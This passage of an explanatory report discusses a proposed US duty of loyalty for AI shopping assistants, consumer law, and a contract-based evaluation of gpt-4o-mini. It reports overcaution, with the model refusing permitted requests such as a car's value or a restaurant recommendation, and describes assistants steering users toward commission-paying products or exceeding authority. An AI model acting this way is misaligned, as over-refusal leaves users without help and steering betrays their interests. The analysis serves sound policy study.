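The clause is also narrower than a human agent's duty, because it requires a detriment to the user. Suppose the best hotel for a user pays the provider a secret $30 commission, and the assistant would have booked it anyway at the same price. A human agent who kept that $30 without the principal's consent would be disloyal. But the assistant's user has lost nothing, so the provider might not have broken this clause.

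The FTC would enforce the act and could remove a provider from its register. When setting fines, it would have to treat each affected user as a separate violation. The draft doesn't give users a right to sue, but Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits would achieve little anyway, because users can't see the steering and usually lose only small amounts.

Suppose steering earns a provider $3 per order and costs each user $20. If one user in 100 found out and recovered the $20, the provider would pay an average of 20 cents per order and keep $2.80. If the FTC instead had a 5 percent chance of proving the practice across all orders, a fine of more than $60 per affected user would make steering unprofitable. If that chance were 1 percent, the fine would have to exceed $300 per user.

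Warner formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending before the Senate commerce committee and expects it to change there. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### What consumer law already requires

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promised independent advice while taking payment for its recommendations would be an obvious target. The FTC's 2024 cases against AI companies concerned similar claims, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated account of what its AI lawyer could do. If a company steered users without promising anything, the FTC might have to show that the practice was unfair. Genasci Smith and colleagues think such a case could succeed, but it is unclear how the agency will approach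 the issue.

FTC guidelines also call for people who endorse products to disclose connections that could affect their credibility, and in theory this should apply to an assistant's recommendations. State laws on electronic transactions may let a buyer undo a mistaken purchase if the system offered no chance to confirm or correct it, though Greenwood cautions that this depends on the state and the facts.

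European Union law requires businesses to disclose when someone has paid for a higher ranking in search results. It also bans fake reviews, as Britain has done since April 2025. British law also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. These rules apply to some of the evidence that assistants read. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars designated large platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. It isn't clear how far rules written for search results would apply to an assistant that buys one product without displaying a ranking.

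The EU and Britain also prohibit practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' decisions. This prohibition is closer to a duty of care than a duty of loyalty, since a business can be diligent and still put its own interests first.

### Objections to the duty

Many assistants work under divided loyalties. Their providers have shareholders, advertisers and business customers, and the published rules for ChatGPT and Claude generally rank a business's instructions above the user's. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in health care and finance already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. They point to a 1974 law on employee benefits, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Similarly, a travel site could promote whatever it liked on its home page but owe the user loyalty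 when its assistant booked a room.

The duty is hard to apply to a shop's own assistant. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the draft as requiring Amazon to run Alexa in the interests of consumers who choose to use it. But the draft covers only an assistant that the user has "expressly authorized" to act. Someone who asks a question in Amazon's search bar may not have authorised anything, and a shop might try to avoid the duty by having its assistant recommend products and leave the user to click "buy". In the e-book experiment, advice alone was enough to sell many more sponsored books.

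People might also trust an assistant too much because it is called a fiduciary. Warner's draft would let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and the FTC or a certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Approval by a certification body would create a presumption of compliance. A user who saw an assistant on a federal register might stop checking its choices, although a loyal assistant can still make mistakes, such as booking the wrong hotel. This seems a better objection to advertising the duty than to imposing it, since the law could hold providers to the standard without letting them market it as a seal of approval.

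Requiring companies to disclose payments would be cheaper than policing their conduct. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose disclosure as one obligation but think it is insufficient, because people need time, attention, skill and an alternative provider to use it. In the e-book experiment, a warning and labels had only a small and uncertain effect. Disclosure might be more useful to a regulator, who could use a list of the provider's paying partners to decide which payments to remove in a test.

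Loyalty to a user can also harm other people. Riedl and Desai mention bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, which leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody buys one. A user could also tell an assistant to make a promise without saying whom it represented, then back out if the deal looked bad. Agency law gives the other party some protection when the agent is human. An agent who conceals that a principal exists can be personally liable for the contract, and one who exceeds the authority the principal gave may have to cover the resulting loss. Nobody can sue software, so the restaurant would have to find the developer or the user. Riedl and Desai therefore want assistants to disclose whom they act for.

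Warner's draft does less for these third parties. It lets platforms cut off assistants that repeatedly facilitate fraud and sets up a government working group to propose protections for businesses. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft doesn't settle who pays when an assistant exceeds its authority because of an error or a manipulated web page. If a user asked for "a good hotel in New York" and the assistant booked a far more expensive one than the user expected, the user, the hotel and the provider could all plausibly argue that someone else should bear the loss.

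### Commissions, defaults and false sources

The duty of loyalty addresses only some of the reasons an assistant might book the wrong hotel. The table covers the case where the provider owes its users both loyalty and care.

| Why the assistant booked the wrong hotel | Loyalty | Care |
|---|---|---|
| It gave weight to a commission | Breached | Not the main issue |
| The provider trained it to favour hotels that pay the provider | Breached | Not the main issue |
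| A default that benefits nobody favoured central hotels | Not breached | Breached if a competent provider would have had it ask |
| Someone planted reviews | Not breached | Breached if reasonable checks would have exposed them |
| The best hotel was missing from its list | Not breached | Breached if a reasonable search would have found it |

A duty that applied only to the assistant's choice would not cover the case in the second row, where the provider's interest shapes the defaults. A duty on the company covers it, although a regulator might need training records to tell this case from the innocent default in the third row.

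Intent is also hard to establish when a default benefits the provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services much more often than models not linked to Google did, but the researchers could not say whether anyone had planned it. Neither Warner's draft nor the Stanford brief requires intent. If Google knew about the preference, profited from it and left it in place, and programmers were worse off, it would be reasonable to treat that as disloyal even if the preference began by accident.

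Riedl and Desai also extend the duty of loyalty to values. In one example, an assistant buys the more expensive of two identical phonographs because the seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the assistant learned to favor in training. They regard this as disloyal because the assistant put other values above the user's. But nobody received a secret payment, and some users would approve of the purchase. It seems better to treat the preference as a default acquired in training, which the provider should disclose and let users change.

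A duty of loyalty might even increase the amount of misleading evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that if assistants act solely for their users and ignore conventional advertising, platforms and sellers will try to influence the assistants instead. A hotel that could no longer pay a commission might spend the money on reviews. Banning commissions would still remove one cause of bad bookings, but a loyal assistant would need to be more careful about what it read.

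### How hard an assistant should look

Warner's draft measures care by what an ordinarily prudent person would do "in a like position and under similar circumstances". For a hotel search, the care required depends largely on whether that person is assumed to read at human speed or, like the assistant, to read hundreds of pages with little effort.

Suppose each hotel is worth between $0 and $100 more to the user than its price, with every amount equally likely, and the assistant learns the amount only by checking the hotel. If the best hotel so far is worth *x* dollars more than its price, checking one more improves the booking by an average of (100 − *x*)²/200 dollars. A sensible searcher stops when that gain no longer exceeds the cost of the next check.

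| Cost of checking one more hotel | Stop at a hotel worth at least | Average number checked | Average worth of the hotel booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $80 | 5 | $90 |
| $0.50 | $90 | 10 | $95 |
| $0.02 | $98 | 50 | $99 |

A busy person who values the time for each check at $2 is being prudent by looking at about five hotels. An assistant that can check one for 2 cents should look at about 50. Holding it to the human standard would give up an average of $9 per booking to save about 90 cents in computing. (This assumes that the assistant can compare the hotels accurately. In Microsoft's simulated market, most models did worse as their lists got longer.)

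A longer search may find the user a better hotel, but the provider pays for it. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee therefore has a reason to stop early, and doing so literally benefits the provider "to the detriment of the user". Treating every such saving as disloyal would be unworkable, because a provider could always search a little more. It makes more sense to judge early stopping under a duty of care, by asking whether further searching would probably have been worth its cost to the user.

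The same comparison can determine when an assistant should verify what it reads. Suppose opening a shop's own page costs one cent and has a 2 percent chance of preventing a purchase that would leave the user $15 worse off. The check saves an average of 30 cents before its cost, so a careful assistant would make it. The standard can't require checks that would not have helped, such as reading five more copies of the same false review.

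A regulator would also need to know what the assistant did. The records in Warner's draft cover actions taken on the user's behalf, so they could show that an assistant opened five pages and then booked. They would not necessarily show why it preferred one hotel, and they could not list hotels it had never seen. Goodman says that such a law needs certain conditions to work, including agent behaviour that consumers can understand, and that those conditions are not yet in place.

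### Testing an assistant against a contract

Greenwood proposes that providers promise specific, observable behaviour in a contract, without waiting for Congress or the courts. Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned an evaluation based on this idea. The evaluation uses a sample contract that sets out the provider's duties and a file that lists the user's limits and preferences, such as a maximum of $200 per transaction.

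The evaluation has 47 scenarios, 40 with consumers and 7 with businesses. In April 2026 Greenwood gave OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini model a prompt based on the contract and the file, then asked it to handle each request. Simple programs checked for particular behaviour, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply as a whole met the contract's requirements.

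| Measure | Scenarios where it applied | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding conflicts of interest | 3 | 3 |
| Offering a chance to confirm | 47 | 47 |
| Overall judgement, consumers | 40 | 33 |
| Overall judgement, businesses | 7 | 7 |

The 100 percent score on conflicts of interest is based on three scenarios. A model that handled such conflicts properly only 40 percent of the time would pass all three about 6 percent of the time. In one scenario, the model was supposed to disclose any affiliate relationships when it recommended televisions, but it passed without doing so explicitly.

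A single reply also can't show that a commission had no influence, because there is no reply without the commission to compare it with.

The perfect score for confirmations overstates the model's performance, because replies that involved no purchase also passed. When a user asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, the model replied that the question "falls outside my authorization". This reply passed the confirmation check because the model had bought nothing, but failed the overall judgement because the model should have looked up the price.

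All seven failed consumer scenarios were unnecessary refusals of this kind. The model treated limits on what it could buy as limits on what it could discuss, and even declined to recommend a restaurant. Greenwood concludes that a prompt full of warnings about duties can make an assistant too cautious to be useful.

The results show that a provider can turn parts of a contract into repeatable tests, and that a small model will follow some clear instructions about its duties. They are much weaker evidence of how a working shopping agent would behave, because the model wrote replies but did not search a shop or make a purchase, and the evaluation did not test whether it could resist hidden instructions on web pages. The evaluation also had no separate score for care. Greenwood presents the scores as a baseline for the evaluation method and says they don't certify any assistant as loyal.

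Using a contract as the standard also lets the provider choose an easy one. If the contract allowed any disclosed commission, an assistant could recommend worse products and still pass. Warner's draft sets minimum duties that no contract could remove. A test like Greenwood's could help check whether assistants meet those duties if it included more conflicts of interest and some false sources.
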